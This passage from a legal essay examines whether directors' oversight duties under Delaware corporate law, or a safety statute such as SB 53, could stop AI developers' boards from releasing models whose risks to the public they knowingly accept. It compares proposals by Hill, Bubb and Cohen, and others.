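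A duty to monitor would therefore not have stopped Board B, which had monitored the danger carefully. Such a duty could still do some good, because directors who have read a warning may decide differently from those who never received one, and would find it harder to deny to a prosecutor that they knew of the danger. Hill adds that judges' opinions can influence boards even when nobody is held liable. That influence may be weak when rivals are racing to release the same technology.

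### Ethics, industry standards and published promises

Hill would also bring ethical violations into the oversight duty. In one of her examples, from the 2008 financial crisis, Goldman Sachs offered its sales staff large rewards for selling a security called Timberwolf, despite doubts about its quality, and targeted buyers who knew little about such products. Under her approach, a board that never asked about such practices would be at fault even if the practices were lawful.

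The difficulty is deciding whose ethics count. Hill herself leaves out some social goals, such as targets for diversity in hiring, because including them would require a more ambitious argument. The difficulty remains even for mass death, because people who all agree that it is bad still disagree about whether to accept a 1% chance of it in return for better medicines. A board couldn't tell which of them is right from an ethical duty stated in general terms.

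Written standards would be more precise. Hill cites the American Law Institute's definition of compliance risk, which includes a company's risk of losses from failing to follow its own code of ethics or a binding industry code. That definition describes a risk for companies to manage and doesn't make every departure from a code a breach of duty. Bubb and Cohen would likewise let courts use official guidance on compliance as evidence of what a reasonable board does, but not as a source of directors' duties.

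Cooter's work suggests when a standard that people develop among themselves deserves to become law. Drivers, for example, can injure others and be injured themselves, so the habits they settle on are likely to reflect both interests. A standard written by AI developers is less trustworthy, because most of the people at risk have no part in writing it. Developers would suffer in the worst catastrophes too, but each also has a competitive reason to prefer a lenient standard.

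A company's own published safety commitments avoid some of these problems. They can be specific, and a judge who enforces one isn't inventing safety policy, because the company chose the commitment. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Delaware's courts could go further and hold that directors act in bad faith if they knowingly break any serious public safety commitment, including one about a model below the statute's computing threshold.

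The best objection is that companies would promise less. Several leading developers have already weakened their promises to pause, and the threat of personal liability would give directors another reason to prefer vague ones. A court could let a company openly withdraw a promise before departing from it, as SB 53 does. That would stop the company from attracting customers and staff with a promise it was secretly breaking, but it would not stop a determined board from going ahead.

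Even a sincere promise achieves little if nobody tells the board when the company breaks it. eXp promised in its policies to investigate all reported harassment promptly. But as McCormick observed, neither its ethics code nor its rules for agents specified how complaints of sexual misconduct should reach the board.

### Bubb and Cohen's two duties

Bubb and Cohen would replace the present oversight duty with two separate duties. The first would protect shareholders and be part of the duty of care. Boards would need reasonable systems for monitoring the company's performance and its significant risks, lawful or not, and courts would ask whether those systems were grossly inadequate. Exculpation clauses would work as they do now, so directors would risk paying damages only if they consciously ignored the duty.

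The second duty would protect the public by requiring systems designed to ensure that the company obeys the law's prohibitions, even in activities that are a minor part of its business. Directors would be liable for gross negligence as well as bad faith, and neither an exculpation clause nor the net loss rule would protect them. Bubb and Cohen give the example of a trucking company that carefully records its drivers' hours but pays them to meet targets they can reach only by driving longer than the law allows. Its board would have to examine the pay scheme as well as the records.

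Board C's directors could breach the first duty even if no law covered their model, because a catastrophe could ruin the company. That would be a real change from *Citigroup*. But under this duty, deaths matter only to the extent that they cost the company money, so an informed board could still decide that the profits justified the risk to shareholders.

The second duty counts harm to the public only where the state has prohibited the conduct. A lawful danger to outsiders therefore falls outside both duties whenever the directors have studied it and think it worth the risk to the company. Bubb and Cohen's arguments would not support a third duty that protected the public even when no law was broken. They answer the charge that the second duty makes directors into social reformers by saying that elected legislators have already made the policy choice, and they could not say this about conduct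 that the law does not prohibit.

Any stricter duty may also drive companies away from Delaware. In May 2026, about four months after McCormick's ruling, eXp's shareholders voted to move the company to Texas. About 80 million shares voted in favour and 36.5 million against, according to Bloomberg Law's *EXp Shareholders Back DExit Plan After Court Loss* (2026). Bubb and Cohen report that eXp had listed pending derivative litigation as a factor in considering the move. They answer that Delaware can't be too lenient either, because a scandal might lead Congress to take over more of corporate law. Congress seems less likely to do that if the scandal involves no lawbreaking.

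### Letting judges decide which dangers are too great

None of these proposals would clearly forbid what Board B did. Only a direct extension of the rule would, and a judge applying it would have to decide when a danger is too great. Board B accepted 1,000 expected deaths. Suppose its model would also speed up medical research and save 5,000 lives. The judge would have to check both estimates, decide whether comparing them is the right test, and consider whether a rival would have released a similar model anyway.

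Shapira finds that courts look for a clear legal obligation in claims like the one against Massey's directors. Judges applying the extended rule would not have that guide. Vagueness alone wouldn't make the rule unworkable, since juries already decide whether a driver took reasonable care or a defendant ran an "unjustifiable" risk. But they can usually draw on long experience of similar accidents, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

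Opponents can also object that unelected judges would be setting safety policy. The economist Milton Friedman similarly complained that managers who give up profit for social goals are in effect imposing taxes and deciding how to spend the money, which is a job for elected governments. The same complaint would apply to a judge who ordered managers to do this. But if the judge doesn't decide how much danger the public must bear, the board does, and the public didn't elect the board either. The judge at least has no financial stake in the answer. The objection is stronger on practical grounds, because a business court has no safety inspectors or research staff and hears only the cases that shareholders choose to bring.

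A narrower rule would avoid most of these difficulties. It would cover only directors who believed that the danger to the public outweighed the benefits and went ahead for profit. The judge would need to decide what the directors believed, not whether they were right. This rule is much easier to defend, but it would probably apply to few directors, because most can persuade themselves that their product does more good than harm. Those who can't may already be reckless or knowingly negligent under existing law.

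### Who would be paid, and by whom

If a model killed thousands of people, a derivative suit would seek compensation for the company's losses, not the victims'. McCormick compares such suits to indemnification, because they move a loss from the company to the person who caused it. This objection is somewhat weaker if the disaster bankrupts the company, because a trustee could then sue the directors on its behalf, and people with claims against the company would be among the creditors who shared the proceeds.

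They would probably share very little, because the damages could far exceed the company's assets, and its directors and their insurers would have much less. The limit on what directors can pay also weakens deterrence. If the catastrophe were as bad as some of the developers' own staff fear, nobody would survive to bring a suit.

Bubb and Cohen cite the economist Steven Shavell, who showed that the case for regulating conduct in advance is stronger when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it. Shareholders could in theory ask a court to block a dangerous release, but asking for an order doesn't by itself excuse them from first making a demand on the board. They would also have to know about the release in time.

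### A statute that forbids the danger

A legislature could instead prohibit the dangerous conduct, and corporate law would then need no extension. Suppose a statute barred companies from releasing a model until independent assessors had confirmed that it met certain safety standards. If Board B's model failed to meet them and the directors released it anyway, they would be knowingly breaking the law, and the expected profit would be no defence. The board would also need a system for monitoring compliance. The company could not escape the statute by reincorporating in Nevada or Texas.

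A statute would answer several objections. Elected legislators would set the standard, and they would set it before a disaster, so directors would know what they had to do and judges would have less need of hindsight. A regulator could enforce the statute without waiting for a shareholder to sue or for the company to lose money.

The best objection is that legislators may not know enough to write such a law, which is why the danger was lawful. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations did not cover most of Anthropic's new models in the law's first year. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would be no easier to apply, because nobody can yet measure that probability reliably and companies would have a reason to produce low estimates.

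Legislators can prohibit some conduct without solving that problem. Even if they can't say how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, they can know that a developer should not test its hacking ability on a system connected to the internet. Cooter's reasoning favours such rules, which specify safe conduct without quantifying the harm. The rules would go out of date as the technology changed, so the statute would need to let a regulator revise them. The regulator could be slow or too close to the industry, but it could order a company to stop before anyone was hurt.
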